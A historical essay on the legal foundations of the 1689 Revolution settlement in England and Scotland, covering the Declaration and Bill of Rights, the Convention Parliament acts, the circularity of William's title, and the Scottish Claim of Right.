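The Lords offered to condemn the dispensing power as James had "exercised and extended" it. The Commons objected that this would seem to approve what Charles II had done. On 12 February the Houses agreed on separate clauses for suspending and dispensing. They declared suspending laws illegal whenever the king did it without Parliament's consent, but dispensing with laws illegal only "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late".

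The Houses did not say how recent "of late" was, or which dispensations had been lawful, so someone holding a grant from Charles II could not have learned from the Declaration whether the grant was valid.

Parliament dealt with the problem that December in the *Bill of Rights*. The act banned all dispensations after the end of the current session, unless the statute itself allowed them or Parliament made an exception by another bill in that session. The ban did not affect charters, grants or pardons made before 23 October 1689. Because it had a starting date and protected earlier grants, the ban was new law, even though it appears in an act that confirms "ancient" rights.

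### Whether the crown came with conditions

Some contemporaries expected William to become king on conditions. Chamberlin (1980), in *The Transformation of the Heads of Grievances into the Declaration of Rights*, quotes the diarists Sir John Reresby and John Evelyn, who both used that word. But they were describing the longer list of heads, before the Commons removed the proposed new laws.

At about ten in the morning on 13 February, both Houses met William and Mary in the Banqueting House at Whitehall. Halifax asked permission to have the Declaration read, and the clerk of the House of Lords read it aloud. After hearing this list of rights, William accepted the crown for himself and Mary, and the Houses went outside to proclaim them, according to the Commons Journal at British History Online. His answer was in little doubt, since the proclamation the Houses had approved the day before already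 stated that the couple had accepted.

On 15 February the Speaker reported William's speech to the Commons, "as near as he could collect" it. In this version, at British History Online, William called the offer the greatest possible proof of the Houses' trust and said, "we thankfully accept what you have offered to Us." He added that he would endeavour to support their religion, laws and liberties, but he did not mention the thirteen rights or promise to observe them. In Macaulay's later account, which The Victorian Web reproduces, William assures the Houses that the laws of England will be the rules of his conduct. That sounds more like a binding promise than the Speaker's version.

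Modern accounts disagree about whether the offer of the crown was conditional on the Declaration. According to UK Parliament's *The Convention and Bill of Rights*, it was not. The National Archives' *James II and the Declaration of Rights* describes an agreement that William and Mary would rule only within new limits, and the *London Review of Books* also refers to "terms set out by the Convention Parliament".

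The wording of the Declaration supports the first view as far as the rights are concerned. The Houses expressed "entire Confidence" that William would protect their rights and then resolved to make him king. They did not say that he would lose the crown if he broke his word, or who would judge whether he had. But he did take the crown on terms about the succession, because he could not leave it to his own heirs ahead of Anne.

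The rights and the crown were closely linked politically. Hampden argued for presenting them together, and Giles Eyre warned that if the Commons sent the Lords separate papers, the Lords might accept one and reject the other. So William had to listen to the rights in public to receive the crown. He and Mary made a clearer promise at their coronation on 11 April, two months after becoming king and queen. They swore to govern according to "the statutes in parliament agreed on".

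Historians also disagree about why the Commons dropped the reforms. Chamberlin notes that Macaulay blamed a shortage of time, Christopher Hill blamed a compromise between Whigs and Tories, and Leopold von Ranke blamed fear of opposition in the Lords. Hill's explanation is weak because leading Whig lawyers such as Pollexfen and Maynard resisted the reforms, while Tories such as Sir Edward Seymour and Musgrave supported securing rights first.

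Chamberlin's explanation is that William objected to any reduction of his powers. There is some evidence for this, since Halifax recorded later in 1689 that William "had no mind to confirm" the articles of the Declaration. But Chamberlin found no direct record of William telling the Convention to shorten the list, and the two early historians who reported such pressure did not name their sources. Pollexfen's legal objection, which he made openly before the committee began work, is enough to explain why the Commons separated old law from new. William's attitude may have made them more willing to leave the new law out.

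### The Declaration before it became law

The Houses ordered clerks to write the Declaration on parchment, enrol it among the records of Parliament and record it in Chancery. This preserved the text but did not make it law, because William's speech of thanks was not royal assent and, on 13 February, nobody had yet declared the Convention a parliament.

Without royal assent, the Declaration could not change the law. Its thirteen rights bound the king and his officers only where the Houses had described existing law correctly. A judge ruling on a dispensation in the summer of 1689 would have had to weigh *Godden v. Hales* against a resolution of the two Houses.

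The transfer of the crown was a harder problem, because the Houses could not present it as old law. They had declared the throne vacant so that they could choose who would fill it. William owed his title to the Declaration, but the Declaration could become law only with his own assent as king.

Members acted as though the Declaration needed legislation to support it. The Houses had resolved to replace the old oaths of allegiance and supremacy, but still needed a statute to do so. In the spring Parliament passed a Mutiny Act, which allowed courts-martial to punish soldiers for mutiny and desertion. It opened the act by repeating that a peacetime army without its consent was illegal, then agreed to keep troops "during this time of danger". The Declaration's rule against standing armies was therefore in a statute months before Parliament confirmed the rest.

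### The Bill of Rights

William assented to the Bill of Rights on 16 December. Parliament's stated purpose was to confirm the Declaration "by the force of a law made in due form", which suggests that members did not think the Declaration already had that force.

The Bill begins with a new description of the Convention. In January William had called it a "full and free" representative of the nation, and the Houses used the same phrase in the Declaration. The preamble to the Bill instead describes the Houses as "lawfully, fully, and freely representing all the estates of the people" on 13 February. The older phrase appears further down, where the Bill copies out the Declaration.

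The members could point to some evidence for "fully" and "freely", since most constituencies had returned members and there had been little interference. "Lawfully", however, was a legal fiction. By December the Convention had passed an act declaring itself a parliament, but William had not assented to it until ten days after the date in the preamble. Members who had spent their first day discussing how to fill seats without a royal seal knew that nobody had lawfully summoned them.

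Parliament worded William and Mary's title just as carefully. It declared that, since James had abdicated and the couple had accepted the crown, they "did become, were, are, and of right ought to be" king and queen by the laws of the realm, but it did not say which law had made them so.

### The exclusion of Catholics

The most important addition was a ban on Catholic monarchs. When the Commons debated it on 29 January, Dolben said that neither statute nor common law prevented a Catholic from being king. John Wildman replied that a Catholic king must acknowledge the pope's supremacy, which was treason in England. Wildman's argument went too far, because it would have meant that James had never lawfully been king.

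On 7 February the Commons resolved that no one who was or had ever been a Catholic should succeed to the crown. One member had pointed out that if Mary, Anne and William all died without children, the crown would go to the Queen of Spain and then the Duchess of Savoy. But the Commons listed the resolution among the matters that needed new legislation, so they dropped it the next day with the other reforms (text at British History Online). William and Mary accepted the crown under a Declaration that contained no religious bar on their successors.

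In the Bill, Parliament barred from the throne anyone who was in communion with the Church of Rome, professed Catholicism or married a Catholic. It also required each new monarch to make the declaration against Catholic doctrine set out in the 1678 act, from which James had been exempt. Parliament still did not name the Prince of Wales, but if he grew up a Catholic he could not inherit, even if he was James's son.

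The bar on a monarch being or marrying a Catholic, unlike the thirteen rights, was a true condition of holding the crown. If a monarch broke it, the people were free of their allegiance, and the crown passed to the next Protestant heir as if the monarch were "naturally dead". Parliament did not say who would decide whether a monarch had secretly converted. But it had accepted for the future that a living king could have an heir, a rule that Nottingham had defended on 6 February and Maynard had rejected, so if another monarch lost the crown for being a Catholic, there would be no vacancy for a convention to fill.

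## The statutes that turned the Convention into a Parliament

William and Mary had accepted the crown, but they could not raise a new tax or change a law without a parliament. A statute of 1660 had turned the assembly that recalled Charles II into a parliament, and the drafters of 1689 copied its title word for word. But Charles was already king in law when that assembly met, whereas William and Mary owed their crown to the Convention itself.

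### The Convention of 1660

The Long Parliament, which first met in 1640, dissolved itself in March 1660 and called an election. The writs went out in the name of the "Keepers of the Liberties of England", the republic's formal title in legal documents. The election rules barred men who had fought for the king, and their sons, unless they had since shown loyalty to the new order. Clarges, who sat in the new assembly, remembered that nobody had observed these rules. The Lords received no summons. General George Monck, the dominant figure in the transition, had intended to keep the peers out, but a few ignored him and took their seats on the first day, 25 April, as Eagles recounts in *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?* (2019).

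On 8 May the assembly proclaimed that Charles had been king since his father's death in 1649. He returned at the end of the month and on 1 June assented to the *Parliament Act 1660*. The act first declared the Long Parliament dissolved. This was necessary because a statute of 1641 had barred that parliament's dissolution except by an act, and no king had assented to its dissolving itself. The act then declared the Lords and Commons now sitting to be "the two Houses of Parliament", as if Charles had summoned them in his own name and attended their opening.

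A proviso let Charles dissolve the assembly in the usual way. Clarges explained the reason thirty years later, in a speech reported in British History Online's *Debates in 1690*. If the people could assemble a parliament by themselves, he said, it might follow that the king could not dissolve it.

Charles II could remedy the lack of royal writs because his title to the throne did not depend on the assembly.

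The act's own validity was still open to doubt, because a bill needed the agreement of the king and both Houses of Parliament, and the bodies that passed this one were not Houses of Parliament until it became law. Sir Edward Seymour later objected that the statute "could not make that a Parliament which was none before". Charles removed most of the doubt by summoning a new parliament in 1661, which confirmed many of the Convention's acts. Nobody who accepted hereditary monarchy could question his right to summon it.

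| | 1660 | 1689 |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the election | The republic, by writ under its own seal | William, by letter |
| How the peers came to sit | They took their seats without a summons | William wrote to the Protestant peers |
| Source of the king's title | Inheritance from Charles I | The Convention's offer of the crown |
| Assent to the act declaring a parliament | 1 June 1660 | 23 February 1689 |
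| Who summoned the next parliament | Charles II | William and Mary |

### The bill of February 1689

On 13 February, the day of the proclamation, the Earl of Shrewsbury summoned Pollexfen and Sir Robert Atkyns to meet King William and give their opinion on "how this present convention may best be turned into a Parliament", according to the letter that Eagles quotes. The Privy Council also discussed the matter. In Macaulay's account, the Whigs wanted to keep the Convention, in which they were strong, while the Tories believed opinion had moved towards them and hoped to gain from an election.

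William addressed both Houses on 18 February. He warned them that Holland was in danger and that Ireland could not wait for "any slow Methods", but left the legal forms to them. The Lords read the bill twice that day and passed it the next. The Commons argued about it on the 19th and 20th, in debates that Grey reports at length.

### Whether to hold a fresh election

Sawyer wanted William to issue writs for a new parliament. He said the voters had sent the members "to this special purpose", to repair the damage done by James's withdrawal, and that the members would break the voters' trust if they did anything more. Three weeks earlier, Sawyer had rejected the idea that power had returned to the people. Now he said he insisted only on "the People's consent".

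A member named Godolphin based the same argument on the official return of his election. He read it aloud and argued that his borough had chosen him only to help obtain "a free and legal Parliament". Treby borrowed the document, translated it, and said it gave Godolphin all the authority he needed. Sir Robert Howard added that if the borough had sent Godolphin to deal with money in an assembly that was not a parliament, "he has the largest Commission I ever heard of".

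Clarges thought a new parliament could meet in 25 days. He said that the usual 40 days' notice was not essential and that there was now a new Great Seal for the writs. He also doubted that people would pay taxes voted by the Convention, or that the judges would enforce payment. Seymour suggested that the members could go on sitting as a council in the meantime. The existing revenue of about £2.1 million a year exceeded the government's spending, so he saw no emergency.

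Sir Thomas Lee noticed a weakness in this plan. If the Convention could not authorise new taxes, it could not authorise William to collect the old ones either, since much of the revenue was James's for life.

Seymour had a sharper objection, based on the oaths required of members. Under an Elizabethan statute, a member of the Commons who entered the House without taking the oath of supremacy lost his seat. An act of 1678 imposed heavy penalties on members of either House who sat without taking the oaths of allegiance and supremacy. Nobody in the Convention had taken them. Seymour argued that by declaring themselves a parliament, the members would admit to having broken these laws. Maynard replied that they could hardly swear allegiance to a king they had voted off the throne, and that the requirement had lapsed.

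Giles Eyre replied that the same objection applied to a new parliament. It would face the same statutes, which only a parliament could repeal, so it too would have to make itself a parliament by passing a law. He asked why, "if a false step must be made," another body of men should make it six weeks later, when the danger might be greater.

An election would have answered Sawyer's point about the voters' consent. The best argument against one was that William's right to issue new writs came from the Convention, so the next parliament would not have had an independent legal foundation. Hugh Boscawen also saw this, and said that if the Convention had no authority, perhaps the throne had never been vacant, "and how will you get a Parliament?"

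The supporters of the bill were less convincing about 1660. Colonel John Birch, who had sat in the 1660 assembly, said that its members had smiled at anyone who doubted its authority and had voted taxes before the act declaring it a parliament. He and others pointed out that its election had been less free than the one in 1689 and that the Lords had met without a summons. These points helped to show that the Convention of 1689 was at least as representative, but they did not answer Seymour's argument that the earlier assembly had the consent of a king "de Facto and de Jure" (in possession and by right) and had lacked only his writ.

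Maynard argued from necessity. He compared Seymour to a man lost in a wilderness who asks for the highway, and said that where they could find no law they must follow the safety of the people. Macaulay's longer, more polished version of this speech is largely a reworking. Maynard was also open about an electoral motive. He thought the clergy were "out of their wits", and that if they had their way at an election, few of the present members would return.

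The Tories could consistently hold that the Convention had the power to change the succession but not to make laws. The cardinals who elect a pope likewise have only limited powers while the office is empty. Macaulay nevertheless thought it absurd that an assembly could change the succession but not authorise the repair of a pier. The Tories' real problem was to explain who had given the Convention the power to change the succession, since they could not say the king and most of them did not want to say the people.

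On 20 February the Commons resolved that the Lords and Commons then sitting "are a Parliament", accepting Maynard's view that they already were one. Several members had wanted to keep any sign of the dispute out of the Journal, but Lee preferred a recorded vote because people outside were talking about it.

### The act of February 1689

William assented to the act on 23 February. Its operative clause, as printed in the modern official text, *The Act 1 Will. & Mar. 1688* (1991), provides that the Lords and Commons who had met on 22 January and were still sitting on 13 February "are the Two Houses of Parlyament", and that they "shall be and are hereby Declared Enacted and Adjudged" to be so, despite the lack of writs. To declare something is to state existing law, while to enact it is to make new law, so a member could support the act whether he thought the Convention was already a parliament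 or was only now becoming one.

The 1660 act, which the drafters used as their model, treated the assembly as if the king had summoned it in his own name. In 1689 they wrote only "according to the usuall Forme", without saying in whose name the imaginary writs had been issued. William had not been king on 22 January, and nobody wanted to use James's name.

The starting date needed care for the same reason. An act normally took effect from the first day of the session in which it passed. Counting from 22 January would have made the statutes begin while the throne was vacant and there was no monarch to assent to them. Parliament therefore provided that this act and the others of the session should begin on 13 February. Scriptorium's *the convention*, which reproduces Tobias Smollett's history, describes this clause. The act also replaced the old oaths for members with a new one to William and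 Mary, which Seymour took on 2 March.

Later statutes likewise refer to the parliament "assembled" on 13 February. This official start date excluded the most important decisions of the winter, because the Houses had voted at least a week earlier that James had abdicated and that the throne was vacant.

### The Recognition Act of 1690

The act of 1689 did not end the doubts. When a new parliament, elected on royal writs, met on 20 March 1690, the Lords began work on a bill to recognise William and Mary and settle the status of the Convention Parliament's acts. The resulting statute is dated 1689 because the session opened five days before the Old Style new year.

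According to the Journal of the House of Lords for 28 March, the bill's original title described the earlier acts as "of full Force and Effect". The House ordered every peer in or near London to attend when it considered the bill in committee. On 5 April it rejected the committee's version of the first enacting clause. The committee had only moved the word "adjudged", so the majority probably disliked the clause itself.

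By Eagles's count, ten peers signed a protest against this vote. The Journal of the House of Lords gives their reasons in full. They cited several medieval parliaments that had defects of form but whose acts had remained law, and described what would follow if the acts of 1689 were void. Tax collectors would have taken money illegally. People who had lent to the government would fear for their security. Anyone who had helped to condemn a man under one of the new acts might face a charge of murder.

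Later that day the House resolved that all the acts "were and are good Laws". After another long debate on 7 April, the peers finished amending the bill, and "were and are" remained in the final text.

If Parliament had enacted in 1690 that the acts of 1689 "shall be" law, people would have had to obey them from then on, but the previous year's taxes and punishments would still have lacked legal authority. Parliament could have added a pardon for everyone involved, but that too would have implied that the Convention had not been a parliament. By including the word "were", the Houses instead maintained that the acts had been valid law from the beginning. Sir Thomas Littleton, an MP, opposed the word "confirmation" because it "strongly implies that it was not so before".

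On 8 April seventeen peers and bishops protested from the opposite side. They said it was "neither good English, nor good sense" to enact that earlier acts "were Laws". If the wording meant anything, they argued, it approved laws made by a parliament without proper writs, which was "destructive to the legal Constitution of this Monarchy". British History Online lists the signatories, who included Nottingham, by then one of William's ministers, and Halifax, who had presided over the Lords in the Convention and offered William the crown.

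The complaint about grammar was weak because Parliament had long passed declaratory acts, which stated what the law already was. Somers told the Commons that in legislation "enacting" could mean declaring that something "was". The constitutional objection was more serious, since using "were" meant accepting that a parliament without writs was lawful in its own right, and a later assembly might cite that as a precedent.

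On 10 April the peers voted to remove the protesters' reasons, including this objection, from the Journal of the House of Lords. Six bishops and Lord Jermyn protested that there was no precedent for doing so. The House also learned that someone had inserted the word "No" into the earlier protest of 5 April, and that the word had then disappeared. The entry does not record where the word was inserted. If it belonged in the opening statement that there was "no Reason to doubt" the last parliament, the change would have reversed the signatories' meaning.

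### The debate in the Commons

The bill also declared that William and Mary "were" king and queen. In the Commons on 9 April, Clarges asked whether they had been so before they "were in being". Others wanted a starting date for the reign. Godolphin warned that without one, people might count it from William's landing and conclude that he was king by conquest. Simon Harcourt feared that an unlimited recognition would override the order of succession in the Bill of Rights.

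Sir John Lowther replied that "were" clearly referred to the time since the couple had accepted the crown, though he half wished nobody had introduced the bill. Godolphin compared the kingdom to a man who rode over Rochester Bridge on a single plank and died of shock when he later realised it. Thomas Wharton lost patience with the lawyers' objections and said the House could listen to them "till King James comes in again".

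A motion to send the bill to a committee failed, and the Commons passed it the same day. British History Online's *Second parliament of King William* records that William assented on 14 April. Gilbert Burnet, by then a bishop, later wrote that the Commons had passed the bill without debate, but Grey reports more than twenty speeches.

In the final text, given in British History Online's *William and Mary, 1689*, Parliament recognised that William and Mary "were are and of Right ought to be" king and queen. It then enacted that all the acts of the previous parliament "were and are Laws and Statutes of this Kingdome". The act, now called the *Crown and Parliament Recognition Act 1689*, is still in force, but Parliament repealed the 1660 act in 1969.

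### The circularity

The act of February 1689 relied on itself, as the following steps show.

1. The Convention had no royal writs, so it needed the act to make it a parliament.
2. The act needed the assent of a lawful monarch, and William gave that assent.
3. William was king only because the Convention had declared the throne vacant and offered it to him and Mary.
4. Under the existing law, no assembly could change the succession unless it was a parliament. The Convention's only statutory claim to be a parliament was the act in step 1.

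The royal assent therefore depended on William and Mary's title, their title on the Convention's authority, and the Convention's authority on the royal assent. This circularity did not arise in 1660, because Charles II's title rested on his birth.

The parliament of 1690 could not resolve this circularity. It had proper writs, but William and Mary had issued them. William also assented to the Recognition Act, so anyone who doubted that he was king in 1689 had the same reason to doubt it in 1690, when the only difference was that he had been in possession of the throne for another year.

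The new parliament also depended on the Convention because its members had sworn allegiance to William and Mary in the form that the Convention Parliament had substituted for the old. If that change was invalid, the Elizabethan statute made every election to the Commons void, and the act of 1678 disqualified the members of both Houses.

Somers, now solicitor-general, told the Commons on 9 April that the present parliament "depends entirely on the foundation of the last". If the earlier acts needed confirmation, he argued, neither parliament could give it. He contrasted this with 1660, when there had been "a King in being" and the next parliament had met on lawful writs. Burnet thought nobody was prepared to answer him.

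Somers meant this as a reason to accept the Convention's authority without further questions. It showed what members would lose by rejecting that authority, but not where the authority had come from. The peers who protested on 5 April had already taken the same reasoning to its conclusion. If the last parliament was void, they wrote, England could not reach a legal settlement "unless a Parliament be summoned by King James's Writ". They expected everyone to find this intolerable, but a Jacobite, as James's supporters were called, could have accepted it.

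The Recognition Act was still useful to people who accepted William as king but were uneasy that the Convention had been summoned without royal writs. In their view, a regular parliament had now recognised the Convention's acts, and a judge or tax collector could cite its statute. The Act was of no use to anyone who rejected William's title.

### The Irish act of 1692

The Irish Parliament passed its own act, the *Crown Recognition Act (Ireland) 1692*, two years later. It reasoned that William and Mary were monarchs of Ireland because they had acceded to the crown of England, to which Ireland was annexed. It used the English formula, "were, are, and of right ought to be", and thanked God for raising them up to deliver Ireland.

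This made the Irish title legally dependent on the English one, so any defect in the English title would also affect the Irish. The act had no clause validating earlier statutes, because Ireland had held no convention in 1689. James had summoned the parliament that met in Dublin that year.

### Hall v Hall

In *Hall v Hall* (1944), an estate dispute in the Hereford County Court, a man representing himself raised the circularity. The Court of Probate Act 1857 damaged his case, so he argued that the Act had never received royal assent.

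He argued that if William was not lawfully king, neither the Bill of Rights nor the Act of Settlement of 1701, which settled the later succession, had valid royal assent. Queen Victoria's title depended on those acts, so by his reasoning she had never lawfully been queen. Her assent to the 1857 act was invalid, as was every royal assent since 1689.

The judge ruled against the litigant without giving detailed reasons, and nobody appears to have argued the point in court since. A statute of Victoria's reign had created the modern county courts, so if the litigant was right, the judge had no power to decide the case in his favour.

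Stanley de Smith and Rodney Brazier suggested a possible answer in their textbook *Constitutional and Administrative Law*. Disputed successions were common in the later Middle Ages, and lawyers came to accept, as a matter of state necessity, that a *de facto* king could summon a lawful parliament. Treby had made a similar point at a conference in 1689, warning that England would lose most of its statutes if only kings in the direct line could make them. A statute of 1495 had also protected subjects who served the king in possession. But Pembroke had told the same conference that an act made under a *de facto* king was void against the rightful one.

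On de Smith and Brazier's view, William could call the parliament of 1690 without a good title because he only needed to be in possession of the throne, which he plainly was. This removes the circularity at step 3 and gives a court a reason to treat Victoria's statutes as law.

The argument from *de facto* kingship works less well for the Convention Parliament, because William was not yet king even in fact when he sent out the letters summoning it in December 1688. A court would have to say either that his later assent was enough to turn the assembly into a parliament, or that the acts of 1689 became secure only in 1690. On the second answer, the acts are law, but the claim that they "were" law before 1690 would be a legal fiction. The oath problem that Somers had raised would also remain, since the members of 1690 were qualified to sit only under one of the acts they were validating.

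## Scotland's alternative: declaring the crown forfeited

James was also King of Scotland, as James VII, and the English Convention could not dispose of the Scottish crown. The two kingdoms had separate parliaments, laws and churches. An assembly in Edinburgh took up the question in March 1689, a month after the English had settled it. Its members knew the English had used the word "abdicated", but resolved that James had "forefaulted", or forfeited, the crown.

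### The Convention of Estates

The Edinburgh assembly was a Convention of Estates, an established institution with no English equivalent. The estates were the groups entitled to sit in the Scottish Parliament: the bishops, the nobles and the representatives of the shires and royal burghs. They all met in one chamber. According to the University of Stirling's *How It Worked*, a parliament needed 40 days' notice. A convention could meet sooner, but it had less power to make laws and judge cases, and only a parliament could try treason and forfeiture.

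Charles II called conventions in 1665, 1667 and 1678 to raise taxes. *The Scottish Parliament and the Politics of Empire* describes a more political convention in 1643, which decided that Scotland would intervene in the English Civil War. The National Records of Scotland's *Scottish Parliament records* says the conventions of that century had "virtual parliamentary status", although a later parliament might re-enact their legislation.

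Cannon's *Convention of Estates* explains that James's flight made it impossible to summon a lawful parliament, so the Scots held a convention instead. This only partly solved the problem, because the king normally summoned conventions too, and William held no office in Scotland.

William dealt with this as he had in England, by asking for advice. On 7 January he called together the Scottish lords and gentlemen who were then in London. They asked him to govern Scotland and to call a meeting of the Estates for 14 March, and he accepted a week later. Archontology's *Scotland* counts 30 lords and about 80 gentlemen among those who signed the request, none of whom had been elected for the purpose.

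The address, printed with William's speech as *To His Highness the Prince of Orange*, also set rules for the election. Only Protestants could vote or sit, with no other "Exceptions or Limitations". In the burghs, all the burgesses would choose the members, rather than the town councils that normally did so, many of which James had filled with his nominees. The Scots therefore widened the burgh electorate, whereas William had kept the customary franchise in England. The rules guaranteed only 25 days between the announcement of an election and the meeting in Edinburgh, which was too short for a parliament but acceptable for a convention.

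### Letters from two kings

*An Account of the Proceedings of the Estates in Scotland, 1689-1690* (Balfour-Melville, 1954) reprints a newspaper that covered the meeting. The writer was probably an English journalist living in Edinburgh and plainly favoured William.

The Convention opened on 14 March with a prayer by the Bishop of Edinburgh, who asked God to restore James. The members then elected the Duke of Hamilton, William's candidate, as president by a majority of 40 over the Marquess of Atholl, whom the bishops supported. They met within range of the guns of Edinburgh Castle, which the Catholic Duke of Gordon still held for James. More than 6,000 men from the strongly Presbyterian west of Scotland soon arrived in the city to blockade the castle.

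On 16 March the members had letters from both William and James. They read William's first, because they had met at his request. He asked them to settle the country on "sure and lasting foundations" and to put aside their quarrels, but in the passages that Archontology prints he did not tell them whom to make king.

James's letter was more dangerous, because a king could dissolve the meeting. Before opening it, the members passed an act declaring themselves "a Free and Lawful Meeting of the Estates" and committing to stay in session until they had secured the Protestant religion and settled the government, whatever James had written. Archontology connects this act with William's letter, but the text in Balfour-Melville names James's. Only six or seven members refused to sign the act. The supporters of James who signed gave up their best legal objection, that nobody with authority had called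 the meeting.

The catalogue entry for *His Majesties letter to the Lords Spiritual and Temporal* shows that James II dated the letter on board ship on 1 March, in the fifth year of his reign. He was on his way to Ireland, where he landed on 12 March. In the letter he demanded obedience and threatened to punish those who refused. The newspaper reported that it put James's own friends "out of Countenance". The record for *A copy of the late King James II. His letter* shows that a London printer soon published it under licence, so William's officials evidently did not fear its effect on readers.

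The English Commons had refused even to open a letter from James, but the Scots listened to one after making sure that it could not stop their proceedings.

### James's supporters leave

Viscount Dundee, a soldier loyal to James, stopped attending the Convention within days. Witnesses reported that he talked to Gordon at a back gate of the castle and then rode away with 40 or 50 horsemen. In a letter of 27 March he complained that armed men had filled the city without authority and that there were plans to murder him. He offered security for his good behaviour until his wife had given birth. The Convention declared him a rebel on 30 March.

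Sir George Mackenzie, James's former lord advocate, also said that someone planned to assassinate him. Members replied that he should see to his own safety, as other men did, but agreed to examine his witness. By late March the newspaper's list of absentees included 19 peers, ten other lay members and most of the bishops, though a few later returned. On 12 April, after the main decisions, the Estates of Scotland's *Act Ordaining the Members of the Meeting of Estates to attend* ordered absent members back on pain of imprisonment.

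The absences increased the majority held by William's supporters, who had probably been in control from the start. They had won the vote for president, and the journalist thought at least 12 of the 15 men on the first committee would follow the English example.

### The vote of 4 April

The Convention appointed a committee of eight nobles, eight shire members and eight burgh members to consider the government. By 30 March they had agreed that the throne was vacant, but not on what should follow. Some wanted Mary to inherit, with William governing only as her husband. Others wanted to combine the offer of the crown with a union of the two kingdoms.

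The resolution's drafters preferred to base the vacancy of the throne on "Male-Administration", or misgovernment, rather than on desertion or abdication. The full meeting approved the resolution on 4 April, with only 12 members against. Seven of the 12 were bishops, and no bishop present voted for it. When one of the bishops offered the usual closing prayer, members warned him that he would pray for James at his peril, so he said only the Lord's Prayer.

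The resolution became part of the Claim of Right, which the Estates adopted on 11 April. In the *Claim of Right Act 1689*, they "Find and Declaire" that James was a Catholic, had acted as king without taking the oath required by law, and had turned a limited monarchy into "ane arbitrary despotick power". They concluded that by doing so "he hath forfaulted the right to the Croune and the throne is become vacant".

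Forfeiture was a familiar penalty in Scotland, where a person condemned for treason lost his lands and titles. "Find and declare" also sounds like a court's verdict. But the Estates were not yet a parliament, so they lacked jurisdiction over an ordinary forfeiture, let alone a king's. They also held no trial and never summoned James to answer the charges, though they had sent a herald to summon Dundee before declaring him a rebel. In the same document that declared the crown forfeited, the Estates condemned James for disposing of other people's forfeited property before any "proces or Conviction".

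### The coronation oath

A Scottish statute of 1567 required the monarch to swear to uphold the Protestant religion and govern by law. James had never taken this oath, as the Scots charged. The charge had no counterpart in England, where he had been crowned in 1685.

James had never taken the Scottish coronation oath, but the legal consequences were less clear. Charles I became king in 1625 and governed Scotland for eight years before taking the oath at his Edinburgh coronation in 1633. In 1681, while James was representing his brother Charles II in Edinburgh, the Scottish Parliament had declared that no difference of religion could bar the next heir or keep him from governing.

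The Estates nevertheless declared that "by the law of this Kingdome no papist can be King or Queen". They added that a Protestant heir could not exercise royal power before taking the oath. If the first rule was already law, James had never been king and had no right to the crown to forfeit. The Estates treated a new rule as an old one, and so avoided admitting that the act of 1681 stood in their way. Their account of why James lost the crown was franker than the English one, but this part of the Claim was as much a legal fiction as anything agreed at Westminster.

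The Estates applied the rule about the oath to William and Mary too. On 11 April they ordered that the couple be proclaimed king and queen, but resolved to go on governing until they heard that William and Mary had accepted the crown and sworn the oath. *The Declaration of the Estates of the Kingdom of Scotland* prints the oath that the couple signed at Whitehall on 11 May.

### The two settlements compared

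| Question | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| What ended the reign? | Misgovernment and departure, with the link left unclear | Misgovernment and ruling without the oath |
| Did the assembly admit deposing James? | No. He had "abdicated". | Very nearly. It found that he had forfeited the crown. |
| What happened to his son's claim? | Nobody ruled on it. A bar on Catholics followed in December. | Nobody ruled on it. The Estates declared a bar on Catholics to be existing law. |
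| When did the assembly become a parliament? | By an act of 23 February, backdated to the 13th | By an act of 5 June, with effect from that day |

The Scots could not easily have argued that James abdicated by leaving. Their kings had lived mainly in England since 1603 and had governed Scotland through commissioners and a privy council. James had never visited Scotland as king, so his flight from London to France made little difference to how he governed it. The Estates did not mention his flight in the Claim of Right.

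William's supporters in Edinburgh also had less need of a compromise word, because they did not need the votes of people who were uneasy about removing a king. The English resolution had to pass a separate House of Lords, but the Scottish bishops and nobles sat in the same chamber as everyone else, and those who objected were easily outvoted.

Even so, the Estates did not use the word "deposed". Cannon summarises the Claim as a declaration that James "had been deposed", but under its wording, as under that of the English resolution, James lost the crown through his own actions. The Estates merely found that he had forfeited it. Unlike the English, they did not have to show that he had meant to give it up.

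Forfeiture raised the problem of who could inherit the crown. A traitor's forfeiture could ruin his family, and one member had protested that the Earl of Argyll should not sit until Parliament reversed his father's conviction. By the same reasoning, James's offence might have excluded Mary and Anne as well as the infant prince. The Estates avoided this by declaring only that James had lost his right, then naming the new monarchs and their successors in the same order as the English had. They did not explain why his son should also lose his right. Two days later, they complained in a separate list of grievances that forfeitures harmed innocent "Airs of Entaile", people due to inherit under a family settlement.

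### From convention to parliament

William agreed to turn the Estates into a parliament "at their Desire", as they recorded in *A Proclamation, Adjourning the Meeting of Estates*, issued on 24 May. They met again on 5 June and passed the *Act Declaring the Meeting of the Estates to be a Parliament* in the names of the king and queen. The act closely follows the English model in excusing the lack of writs, and makes it high treason to challenge the new parliament's authority "upon any Pretence whatsoever".

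The act was as circular as its English counterpart, but it applied only to the estates "now met together this fifth of June" and did not claim that they had been a parliament in April. This was more honest than the English backdating, but it meant that a body that was not then a parliament had declared the forfeiture and offered the crown. The modern official collection nevertheless lists the Claim of Right as an act, chapter 28 of 1689.

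The new parliament also had a different membership. The act describes the three estates as nobles, barons and burghs, and omits the bishops, who had been present in March.

### Was Scotland's settlement more radical?

Harris (1999), in *The People, the Law, and the Constitution in Scotland and England*, writes that historians used to see the English Revolution as cautious, even Tory, because James had officially abdicated and the Convention claimed only to restore old rights. They saw Scotland's as the Whig revolution, because James forfeited the crown through tyranny and the victors remade both church and state. Harris thought that research on the two countries had since fallen "out of sync", and compared them directly. His notes show how far the labels had shifted, since Ian Cowan had described the Scots as "reluctant revolutionaries" and W. A. Speck had used the same phrase for the English.

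The older contrast describes the removal of James well but the statements of rights less well, because the Scots also claimed to be asserting "antient rights and liberties" as their ancestors had done. Like the English Commons, they separated existing law from reforms, which they put in the list of grievances.

The Scottish Estates did not always separate existing law from demands for reform. In the opening charges of the Claim of Right, they accused James of keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent, which they called contrary to known law. But they left the general rule against such armies out of the rights that followed and listed it among the grievances, which suggests that they doubted it was law. They also put the abolition of bishops in the Claim, justifying it by the wishes of "the generality of the people" without saying that having bishops was illegal. The English had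 kept demands of this kind out of their Declaration.

### Candour and armed resistance

Scotland's franker settlement met more armed resistance than England's. Gordon held Edinburgh Castle until 13 June. Dundee raised an army in the Highlands and defeated William's forces at Killiecrankie in July, but died in the battle. His successors failed to take Dunkeld, and fighting continued in the Highlands for more than a year.

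The dates make it unlikely that the word "forefaulted" caused the fighting. Gordon was holding the castle before the Estates met, and Dundee had left by 19 March, more than two weeks before the vote. By then James was in Ireland with an army, a short sea crossing from western Scotland. His Scottish supporters had practical reasons to fight, and would have had them even if the Estates had copied the English resolution. Highland clans also had local feuds to pursue.

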